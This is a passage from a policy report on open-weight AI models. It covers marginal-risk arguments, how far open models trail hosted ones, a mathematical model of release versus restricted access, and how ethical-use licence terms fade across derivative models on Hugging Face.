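Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second, so their method can produce findings against open weights as well as for them. They also used it to examine seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left the argument incomplete. Those six may still be right, but none was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk.

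The conclusion about software flaws was provisional because it relied partly on a lack of evidence in early 2024, when models were far weaker, and partly on the assumption that defenders would keep their advantage. GLM-5.2's results on hacking tasks are a good reason to repeat the assessment, and so is the breach at Hugging Face, although the models behind it were private.

Marginal risk alone cannot settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The decision also depends on the alternative to publishing. Publishing a model may add a great deal compared with not releasing it at all, but much less compared with offering it as a badly guarded hosted service.

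### Many small additions

The main objection to marginal risk is that many releases can each add very little while the total rises a great deal. Let *E*₀ be the extractable capability of the best model available at the start, and *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on the level after each new release. If every developer compares its model with the best one already available, the additions sum to

(*E*₁ − *E*₀) + (*E*₂ − *E*₁) + … + (*E*ₙ − *E*ₙ₋₁) = *E*ₙ − *E*₀

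The baseline moves up with every release, so limiting how much each release adds does not limit the total. On the invented test above, a reviewer who allowed up to three added tasks per release would approve 25 releases that each added two, and together they would take the best available model from 20 tasks to 70.

*marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers can make any addition look acceptable by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. The essay at first assumed that with three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the risk must be at least a tenth of the total. A commenter replied with a made-up case in which each developer had an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI had a 90% chance of being unsafe. With two developers the risk would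 be 86.4%, and a third would raise it only to 89.3%. The essay's author conceded the point about shares. But the example also supports the essay's objection to judging developers by what they add, since the third developer could truthfully call its contribution small when catastrophe was already very likely.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to this kind of comparison in some way. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the rival. Microsoft's framework named open-weight models as a point of comparison.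 An open release might therefore raise risk indirectly, by giving companies with hosted models a reason to relax their own safeguards.

Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that a second model of equal capability adds nothing. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, and two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either alone. Total harm could therefore rise even when no new model beats the best existing one, and adding up test scores would miss this.

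One reply is to measure every release against the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use, and recommends that they state which one they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Against a fixed baseline, the 25th release in the example would add 50 tasks. Wallace and colleagues advise open-weight developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds, in case a series of releases reaches dangerous levels without any single large jump.

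A fixed baseline would show the rise in capability, but no single developer could stop it. If a rival has already published a model that completes 68 tasks, withholding one that completes 70 keeps only two tasks out of reach. Defenders of open weights can therefore acknowledge the rise and still deny that any particular developer should withhold a model. Their case is weaker when all the developers could hold back together, or when a comparable model would take a long time to appear.

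Another reply is that defences also improve. Tse and colleagues treat a society's ability to withstand harm as part of the danger threshold, so the same model could be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable later. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones, which would give the closed models' owners time to prepare for a dangerous open-weight AI. The essay applies this argument to AI systems that try to take over, and treats misuse by people as more troubling. A lead of a few months helps only if someone uses it to prepare, and many hospitals and small firms take longer than that to fix known flaws in their software.

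Benefits can accumulate too. *when is it important that open weight models aren't released*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that at the level of capability it discusses, open weights reduce the risk of losing control of AI by supporting safety research outside the big companies and making the public more aware of what AI can do. It also says that open weights may help outsiders make AI more capable, and that this is probably harmful on balance. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to weigh them against the added risk of misuse.

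### How much testing a release needs

Testing every small model as extensively as OpenAI tested gpt-oss would be wasteful. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with tests that require few resources, such as simple multiple-choice questions, because a model that clearly fails these is unlikely to succeed at harder, more realistic tasks. When developers have no earlier estimate of a model's risk, the paper lists open availability as one of the signs that can guide the choice of test. For open-weight models, a low score on a simple test is reassuring only if the model tried to answer, because a refusal can look like a failure but gives no evidence of what capability users could extract.

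Tse and colleagues would scale testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpassed them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This is sensible for a single release, but it ties the amount of testing to another moving baseline. If closed models keep improving, an open-weight model could be much more dangerous than its predecessors and still qualify for the lightest checks. Perhaps for this reason, Tse and colleagues would also have developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a stricter threshold.

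Current practice is far from either proposal. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four approaches to evaluating open-weight models in proportion to their risk, then reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Many of the others may be harmless, but the lack of testing also makes it harder for more careful developers to work out what a new model adds. They need to know what a skilled user could extract from existing models, and for most of those they would have to run the tests themselves.

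## Speed of diffusion: who is delayed when a model is withheld

Withholding a model keeps its capabilities from people only until they find a substitute. A criminal group with money and skilled staff may find one much sooner than a small hospital. Whether withholding makes anyone safer therefore depends on whom it delays and for how long.

Four lags matter here: the time open-weight models take to match the best hosted ones, the time between a release and its first derivatives, the often longer time before a given person uses the released model effectively, and the time defenders take to repair a flaw in their software once someone has discovered it. Researchers have often measured the first lag but have hardly measured the other three.

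### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparing models of different ages. Raschka matched each open-weight model with the first publicly available hosted model that equalled its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had been released in the 29 days since.

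Among earlier flagship models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the day its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on that index in October, scored as high as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier.

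In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cybersecurity gap between open-weight models and the best hosted models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The range in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has fewer networks than short tasks and considers the network result weaker evidence.

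AISI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new networks with stronger defences. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it matched a hosted model from June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

The estimates differ partly because they cover different abilities and models. Epoch AI's October figure describes GLM-5.3, and Moonshot had not yet published the weights of K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, while Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general capability index for the first part of 2026.

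The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 sets of test questions. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public sets but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, which would make their models look closer to the best hosted ones than they are.

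Even scales from the same testing company can give different results. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53. Raschka avoided that index because its tests change between versions.

A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much better the hosted models are. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and a lag of a few months matters more after a jump like that. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar result for Kimi K3 from a joint test by AISI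 and CAISI.

All these measurements start when a hosted model is released. Its developer had the capability earlier, and Raschka points out that private models may have reached the same scores before any public one. The full delay between when a capability first exists and when it appears in downloadable weights is therefore longer than the published lags, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

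### From release to derivatives and effective use

Individual cases suggest that the first derivatives of an open-weight model usually appear soon after its release, though no published study seems to have measured the delay. By March 2026, about two months after Kimi K2.5 came out, Cursor had trained and launched a derivative, Composer 2. Quantised versions can appear even sooner because they usually need no further training.

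Sometimes the developer supplies smaller versions itself. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that DeepSeek published six smaller models alongside R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had distilled them from R1, so they are not strictly derivatives, but they let people with modest computers use something similar to R1 on the day it was released.

Some people may not be able to use a model effectively until long after its weights are published. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access, and recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model. A company with a data centre could start almost at once, but someone with only a gaming PC had to wait for a smaller model of similar ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a gaming PC catch up with the best hosted ones within a year.

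People without the hardware can use a hosting company, and low prices make this easier. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks, using 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek run did not get as far. These estimates use advertised prices and exclude staff and everything else that an attack or a defence requires.

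Access to the same model may help attackers sooner than defenders. The Next Web cites Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says that attackers move faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be partly right, because a defence may take longer to install but then protect far more people. Neither offers a measurement of how long either side takes.

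### From discovering a flaw to repairing it

AI can now find software flaws faster than many organisations can repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that restricted access works. Still, the dates show that a rival's release can end the defenders' head start, whatever the original developer decides.

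Users aren't protected from a software flaw until they receive the repair, and publishing the repair can help attackers in the meantime. Firefox's developers publish changes to the web browser's code before users receive the update. An attacker can study a change to work out which flaw it repairs, then attack people who still have the old version.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack required only one click from the victim. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Even a software team that repairs its code quickly may now be exposed during the days or weeks before the update goes out.

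More discoveries also mean more work for the people who handle them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious disclosures in October 2026 that strained emergency response teams. Lambert sees the strain as a sign that people are doing the necessary repairs. In July, the White House had announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check such findings, rank them and pass them to defenders. Commey found that Gold Eagle had begun sorting them, but that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

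### A model of who gets a substitute first

Commey's paper works out what these delays imply for a laboratory whose model is useful for both attack and defence. It compares the laboratory's choices by their total effect on society, leaving aside the company's profit.

Three groups can use the capability. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can try to steal weights, train their own models or use a foreign release instead. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many scattered organisations and people who maintain software.

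| Policy | What the laboratory does | What it gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | It keeps the model hosted and decides who may use it. | Few defenders benefit. |
| Defender-first window | It lets selected defenders use the model, then publishes the weights with safeguards. | Other defenders wait, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. |
| Safeguarded open release | It publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards. | Opportunists gain access, and the safeguards hinder some defensive work. |
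| Minimally restricted release | It publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards. | Opportunists face less friction, and the assumed permanent loss is larger. |

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, so the safeguards deter only opportunists. In the standard version of Commey's model, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective.

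The time each group waits for a substitute is random. Commey uses an exponential waiting time, which means that the chance of success in the next week is the same however long the group has already waited. The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the rate of success per year, with λ_S for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for defenders. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is

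exp(−λ*t*)

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Several independent routes to a substitute simply add their rates. If theft would take two years on average (a rate of 0.5) and waiting for a rival's release four years (0.25), the combined rate is 0.75 and the average wait is 16 months.

Commey's standard values are λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70, which give average waits of about 13 months for adversaries and 17 months for defenders. These values are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured either rate.

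### What release adds for each group

Suppose the laboratory is deciding whether to publish now, and cares about what each group can do in one year's time. Publishing gives everyone the capability, but it adds nothing for people who would have had a substitute by then anyway. The expected gain is therefore the model's usefulness to a group, *q*, multiplied by the chance that the group would still be without a substitute:

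expected gain = *q* × exp(−λ*t*)

With a usefulness of 1 for both groups and *t* = 1 year, release adds exp(−0.95) = 0.387 units for adversaries and exp(−0.70) = 0.497 units for defenders. Defenders gain more because a larger share of them would still be waiting under restriction.

This advantage is fairly fragile. Adversaries would gain more if the model were more than about 1.28 times as useful for attack as for defence, or if defenders found substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, with λ_S = 0.2 and λ_D = 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. Opportunists gain the most, nearly a full unit, because they have almost no other route to the capability, so a laboratory that looked only at sophisticated adversaries and defenders would miss them.

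Commey also adds up access over all future years, counting later years for less. The discount rate, ρ (rho), is 0.35, so access a year from now counts for about 30% less than access today. Under restriction, a group's expected access, in discounted years, is

λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Under restriction, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, compared with 2.86 for someone who has the capability from the start. Adversaries therefore lose 0.77 discounted years and defenders lose 0.95. Restriction leaves adversaries with the advantage whenever λ_S is greater than λ_D.

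A further result says when publishing beats controlled access. Imagine first that adversaries could never find a substitute. Publishing would then usually do net damage, and θ (theta) is that damage as a fraction of all the harm adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, publishing is better if

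λ_S > ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

With θ = 0.6 the threshold is 0.525, so Commey's rate of 0.95 favours publishing. With θ = 0.8 it is 1.4, and the same rate favours control. A higher rate favours publishing because withholding achieves less the sooner adversaries would have had the capability anyway. More productive defenders usually lower the threshold. Sometimes there is no threshold. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or permanent losses are severe enough, control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. Publishing is always better if its other benefits are so large that it would do no net damage even without substitutes.

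### When a head start for defenders works

Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they finish installing protection in time. They must do so before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the weights. Let μ (mu) be the rate at which selected defenders complete this work and τ (tau) the length of the window in years. The chance that a typical defender succeeds is

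μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S) × τ))

The first part is the chance that the defender would finish before the adversary if the window never closed. The second part lowers that chance to account for the possibility that the window closes before either finishes.

Commey's standard value for μ is 2.5, which corresponds to an average of almost five months. At that value, a two-week window succeeds about 9% of the time, and a window of 1.72 years about 72%. Both percentages follow from assumed rates and are not forecasts for any real release.

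Developers have tried delays of about two weeks. Moonshot published the weights of K3 eleven days after opening hosted access and those of K3.1 Pro after twelve, and Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Any paying customer could use the hosted models in the meantime, so these were not true defender-first windows.

A two-week window fails mainly because defenders take an average of five months to deploy. Even if adversaries never found a substitute, the window would succeed only about 9% of the time. If defenders took an average of one month, the chance would rise to about 36%.

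The 1.72-year window is the best under Commey's standard assumptions, but most of its protection comes early. A one-year window succeeds 70% of the time. In the model, the extra months are worthwhile mostly because they delay opportunistic misuse and the permanent loss from publishing. Commey capped windows at two years and warns against treating the result as a recommendation because it is so close to that cap.

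### What a three-month lag changes

If we treated Raschka's three-month lag as the adversaries' average wait, λ_S would equal 4, and by these formulas release would add only 0.018 units to adversaries after a year, compared with 0.497 to defenders. Publishing would therefore look very favorable.

But defenders get the new open-weight model that ends adversaries' three-month wait on the same day. If both groups wait three months on average, publishing adds 0.018 units to each and the defenders' advantage disappears. If a full substitute is certain to arrive after exactly three months, publishing now makes no difference a year later to anyone able to run the substitute. Just before the substitute arrives, at Commey's original rates, publishing has added a large amount to both groups, 0.79 units to adversaries and slightly more, 0.84, to defenders.

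A rival's release also ends any head start, however long the original laboratory keeps its own weights private. The table uses the formula for the defender-first window with a deployment rate of 2.5.

| What adversaries can use instead | Chance of success, two-week window | Chance of success, long window |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes at Commey's assumed rate | 9% | 72% after 1.72 years |
| The same, plus a rival open-weight model after six to seven months | 9% | 60–63% when the rival arrives |
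| The same, plus a rival open-weight model after three months | 9% | 42% when the rival arrives |
| Substitutes after three months on average, at random times | 9% | 38% after 1.72 years |

For hacking, the six-to-seven-month row is the most relevant, because Raschka's three-month lag is for general ability. Faster deployment would help considerably even with a three-month lag. If selected defenders needed only a month on average to deploy, a three-month head start would succeed 89% of the time.

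The measured lag also does not represent everyone's wait. An adversary with a data centre may be able to use a new open-weight model within days, while a small organisation that relies on ordinary computers may wait up to a year for one that its machines can run. This difference resembles the unequal access in Commey's model, but it is a weaker argument for publishing than it appears, because the organisation could not run the largest models even if developers published them sooner. It would have to rely on a hosting company or wait for a smaller version.

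### Which policy wins across 2,048 sets of assumptions

Since nobody knows the true values, Commey varied thirteen inputs at once, including both groups' rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the value of open access and the permanent loss from publishing. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of values, spread evenly across the chosen ranges, and found the best of the four policies for each.

Safeguarded open release came first most often, at 43.6% of the points. The defender-first window won 31.3% of them and controlled access won 18.3%, which left 6.8% for minimally restricted release. The most useful result is how these shares change with the inputs. Controlled access ranked first at 2.5% of the points in the quarter of points with the least opportunistic misuse and at 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share fell from 25.3% in the quarter where adversaries got substitutes most slowly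 to 12.9% in the quarter where they got them fastest. It also fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of wider access increased. Speed of diffusion therefore affects the ranking, but it is not the strongest influence.

These percentages are shares of a set of invented cases, not probabilities that a policy is right, and Commey chose how far each input could vary. Spreading the cases evenly across those ranges gives every combination of inputs equal weight, although some may be far more realistic than others. With narrower ranges, controlled access won 7.7% of the cases and minimally restricted release 0.5%. With wider ranges, their shares rose to 32.3% and 10.6%, while safeguarded open release fell to 33.4%, barely ahead of controlled access.

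Some wins were also very small. Of the 642 points where the defender-first window came first, 118 were near ties with the next policy.

The ranges may also miss the situation that the measured lags suggest. Even the widest set caps λ_D at 1.5, so defenders wait at least eight months on average. That may be realistic for a hospital, but not for a well-equipped security company that can download K3.1 Pro as soon as anyone else.

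### How far to trust the model

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently of each other. At the standard rates, this gives a 30% chance that after one year an adversary has a substitute and a defender does not. A major open-weight release reaches both on the same day, so such one-sided outcomes should be rarer among people with the hardware to use it. These outcomes strongly affect the results of the full model, where harm grows faster than the adversaries' lead. Assuming independence therefore makes controlled access look worse than it would if the average waits were the same but both sides often got their substitutes together.

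The selected defenders might also leak the model or have it stolen, which would weaken the case for a head start because adversaries would gain access through the programme meant to stop them. Commey leaves out both this risk and repairs that do not work, so the 72% figure is probably too high even if the assumed rates are correct.

The model also oversimplifies access by assuming that a group either has an adequate substitute or does not. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was a substitute for four-month-old hosted models on short hacking tasks, but only for a much older one on a complete attack. On the 32-step network, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A criminal who needs help with one step may therefore have a substitute months before one who wants an AI model to run the whole operation.

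Grouping people into a few classes hides similar differences. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes possible attackers by six characteristics: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they are prepared to work. A wealthy group with little expertise and a skilled person with no money could both wait a year for a substitute, but for different reasons. The same release might help only one of them. Someone using Commey's formulas for a real decision would need a separate rate for each kind of attacker and each dangerous task.

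Anyone using Commey's model has to supply the expected loss from catastrophe, a one-time loss equal to the chance of a disaster multiplied by its size. The standard value is 0.38 units for safeguarded open release and zero for controlled access. With these values, safeguarded open release beats controlled access by about 0.35 units, so raising its expected loss to about 0.73 would make the two equal. A 1% chance of losing 38 units gives the standard value. A 1% chance of losing 100 units would give an expected loss of 1, and controlled access would then be clearly better than immediate release. Because the defender-first window postpones the loss, it would still beat both until the expected loss reached roughly three times its standard value.

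Controlled access can also lead to disasters, such as someone stealing a provider's models or a government seizing control of them. When Commey varied the expected loss from such events, the share of points where controlled access won fell from 25.8% in the lowest quarter of the range to 12.7% in the highest. People who agree about every delay can still disagree about whether to publish a model if they have different views of how likely and severe these disasters are.

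## Accountability: who must answer for a model after it has been copied

If a model contributes to harm, the people affected will want to know who must answer for it. They can start with the provider if the model is hosted, but several people may have modified and re-uploaded an open-weight model before it reached the person who used it.

### The four parts of accountability

Recent writing on AI often borrows the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) explains it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person, an organisation or the general public. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adds that anyone harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always has a right to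 demand explanations. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, also requires agreed standards for judging the actor.

Bovens's definition assumes that the actor is known. With copied models, the actor's identity can be the hardest thing to find out, so it helps to divide accountability into four parts, two of which come before any explanation. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) describes how the launch of Composer 2, Cursor's derivative of Kimi K2.5, involved most of these parts.

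| Part | What it requires | What happened with Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the model to its sources | Someone can establish which models it came from. | Within hours, an independent developer found the link to Kimi in responses from Cursor's programming interface. |
| Identifying a responsible party | Someone can name the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. | Cursor had built and launched the product under its own name. |
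| Obliging that party to explain | The party must give its reasons to people entitled to ask. | A Cursor co-founder acknowledged that leaving out the base model was a mistake, apparently because of public attention and not a legal demand. |
| Making it repair or pay | The party must correct the fault or compensate those affected. | Moonshot made no public demand. |

This case was easy because Cursor is a well-known company and the product had more than a million daily users. If an anonymous uploader had made the same model, someone might still have traced it to Kimi, but there would probably have been nobody to question.

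Accountability differs from safety and transparency, and a model can have any one of the three without the others. Suppose an anonymous user uploads a small, undocumented model that sorts photographs of birds. The model is safe, but outsiders don't know how its maker trained it and nobody answers for it. Suppose another anonymous user removes a powerful model's refusals, then publishes the weights, the training data and a full account of the method. This release is transparent, but it is dangerous and again nobody answers for it. Now suppose a company runs a hosted chatbot that gives harmful medical advice, and keeps its weights, data and tests secret. The chatbot is neither safe nor transparent, but the company is accountable because a court can make it fix the fault and compensate a patient.

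### How quickly a model's terms disappear

Each time people copy, change and re-upload a model, "attribution and accountability thin out", according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured part of this process on Hugging Face by tracking ethical-use restrictions, which are licence terms that forbid uses such as surveillance or making malware.

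The researchers took a snapshot of 2,142,823 public model repositories in October 2025. Their software used the hub's tags, the model cards and the models' names to extract 1,033,781 links between a model and the one it came from, including links through distillation. To check the software, the researchers had GPT-5 read the pages of 417 models and list each one's parents. The software's links scored 94% against that list on a measure that penalises both missed parents and false ones. The software did worse on models without a parent, correctly assigning no parent to only about 69% of them.

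Another program then scored each licence and classified it as restricted if it had at least one point. Words for harms counted only in passages with restrictive phrases such as "must not" or "prohibited". The first serious harm, such as weapons or surveillance, added 1.5 points, and each further one added half a point, up to a total of 2.5. Milder terms such as "spam" or "privacy" added 0.4 each, up to 1.2, so a licence with only milder terms needed three of them to count as restricted. A reference to an acceptable-use policy added one point. If a model had no licence file of its own, the program used the standard text of the licence named on its page. On 200 licences that GPT-5 and a human had labelled, the program identified 81 of the 89 restricted ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 111.

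The researchers started with 1,916 models that had restrictions and no known parent, and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten derivation steps. They took two measurements that are easy to confuse.

The first was retained restrictions, meaning the share of descendants whose own licence information still shows an ethical-use restriction. This share halves about every 1.31 derivation steps. If *h* is the number of steps from the original, a curve with that half-life is

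retained share ≈ 2^(−*h* ÷ 1.31)

which gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

The second was the auditable share, meaning the share of descendants for which public information is sufficient to work out whether restrictions apply:

auditable share = 1 − (share with missing information + share with ambiguous information)

Licence information counts as missing if the model has no usable information of its own. It counts as ambiguous if the model has some but an ancestor has none, or if someone merged models with conflicting terms and left too little evidence to settle the conflict. The auditable share was 0.38 after one step, rose above 0.5 at some points between two and four steps, then fell to 0.26 after six and 0.09 after seven. Xu and colleagues call the first step at which the share is 0.2 or less the "governance horizon", and put it at seven steps.

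Whether a model keeps its source's use restrictions is a separate question from whether its licence history can be audited. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model released under OpenRAIL, a family of licences whose use restrictions are meant to carry over to derivatives, and publishes the result under the permissive MIT licence. The restrictions are lost, but the model is still auditable because a reader can see both licences and spot the conflict. If someone instead merges a restricted model with one that has no stated terms and keeps the restrictions, the result is not auditable because one parent's terms are unknown. Retention is calculated over every pairing of a restricted source with a descendant, while the auditable share includes each descendant once, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

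Even for direct derivatives, a reader could not work out the terms in 62% of cases. This one-step figure probably matters more than the seven-step limit, because most derivatives are within a few steps of an original. The seven-step limit also depends on the researchers' choice of 0.2 as the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.4, the limit would be one step.

The study measures restrictions as they appear in the public record, but a restriction may still bind people legally after it disappears from a model's page. The researchers could follow a derivative only if they could identify its parent. If an uploader hid a model's origins well, its descendants were not counted, so tracing may be harder in practice than these figures suggest.

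Merging may weaken restrictions slightly. Among merged models whose parents had mixed terms, 6.6% carried a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents with known terms were all restricted. The difference remained at two to three percentage points after several statistical adjustments, but some of it could reflect remaining differences in the models' ages.

### Why software packages keep a clearer trail

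To find out whether openness itself causes this loss, Xu and colleagues studied the Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers publish reusable software packages. They started with packages under the GPL and similar licences, which require modified versions to keep the same terms, then traced the packages that use them, directly or through other packages. They scored each licence from 0, for permissive terms, to 1, for the strictest.

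The average score fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42 from the third step to the fifth. It rose to 0.78 at the sixth, but only 80 packages were that far from a source. An exponential curve fitted the loss of restrictions on Hugging Face very closely but fitted PyPI badly.

Xu and colleagues explain that a Python package lists its dependencies in a machine-readable form. Those dependencies keep their own pages and licences, so anyone can trace them. A derivative model contains an altered version of its parent's weights, and its maker has to separately record where those weights came from and on what terms.

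This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison can't establish it. Terms on PyPI also weakened by nearly half in the first step, so machine-readable lists alone don't preserve them. The PyPI score measures how strict the terms are, not whether a reader can determine them, and PyPI packages seldom lack a licence. Programmers have decades of experience with the GPL, while ethical-use licences are new. Any of these differences could have contributed to the flatter curve.

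### What a hub rule could change

Xu and colleagues also simulated three rules that a hub could apply to models without usable licence information. The first gives such a model the strictest terms found among its ancestors. The second lets it inherit terms only if its ancestors' terms agree. The third, mandatory declaration, lets it inherit terms where possible and otherwise has the hub label it restricted.

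The researchers varied the enforcement rate, which is the share of these models that the hub reaches. They ran each case 500 times with different random selections. The table gives the average number of steps before the auditable share fell to 0.2, and the brackets show the range covering 95% of the runs.

| Rule | 25% enforcement | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit the strictest terms | 7.0 (7) | 7.0 (7) | 8.5 (7 to over 30) | over 30 |
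| Inherit only if ancestors agree | 7.0 (7) | 7.0 (7) | 8.4 (7 to over 30) | over 30 |
| Mandatory declaration | 7.3 (7 to 9) | 8.5 (7 to 13) | 19.8 (8 to over 30) | over 30 |

Inheritance alone does not change the limit when enforcement is below 50%. Mandatory declaration starts to change it at 25% enforcement, but only by a third of a step on average, and in most runs the limit stayed at seven.

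Mandatory declaration and an inheritance rule give different results when the model at the root of a chain has no stated terms. Suppose someone merges model A, which has restrictions, with model B, which has no stated terms and no ancestor with any. The merged model C has a clear licence, but it counts as ambiguous because B's terms are unknown. An inheritance rule cannot resolve this because B has no terms to inherit. Mandatory declaration gives B a default label, which can also settle the status of C and of anything made from it.

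Fully enforcing the inheritance rules raises the limit past 30 steps. Models like B remain unclassified, but they don't affect the limit because it describes only descendants of models with stated restrictions. A hub could therefore report a much deeper limit while many of its models still had no known terms.

A more serious objection is that a default label lets people classify a model but does not make anyone obey the label. If B's uploader is anonymous, the label does not identify them, oblige them to explain anything or stop a downloader from using B for surveillance. The label might also be wrong, since the uploader may have meant to allow every use or may have had no right to license the model. The simulation assumes that the hub assigns a definite label to every model it reaches, and does not test whether people follow the labels.

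Clear licence terms have failed to prevent prohibited uses before. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly prohibited this. A declaration rule would therefore mainly help people who want to comply, such as a company checking a model before building a product on it.

### Licences without their text

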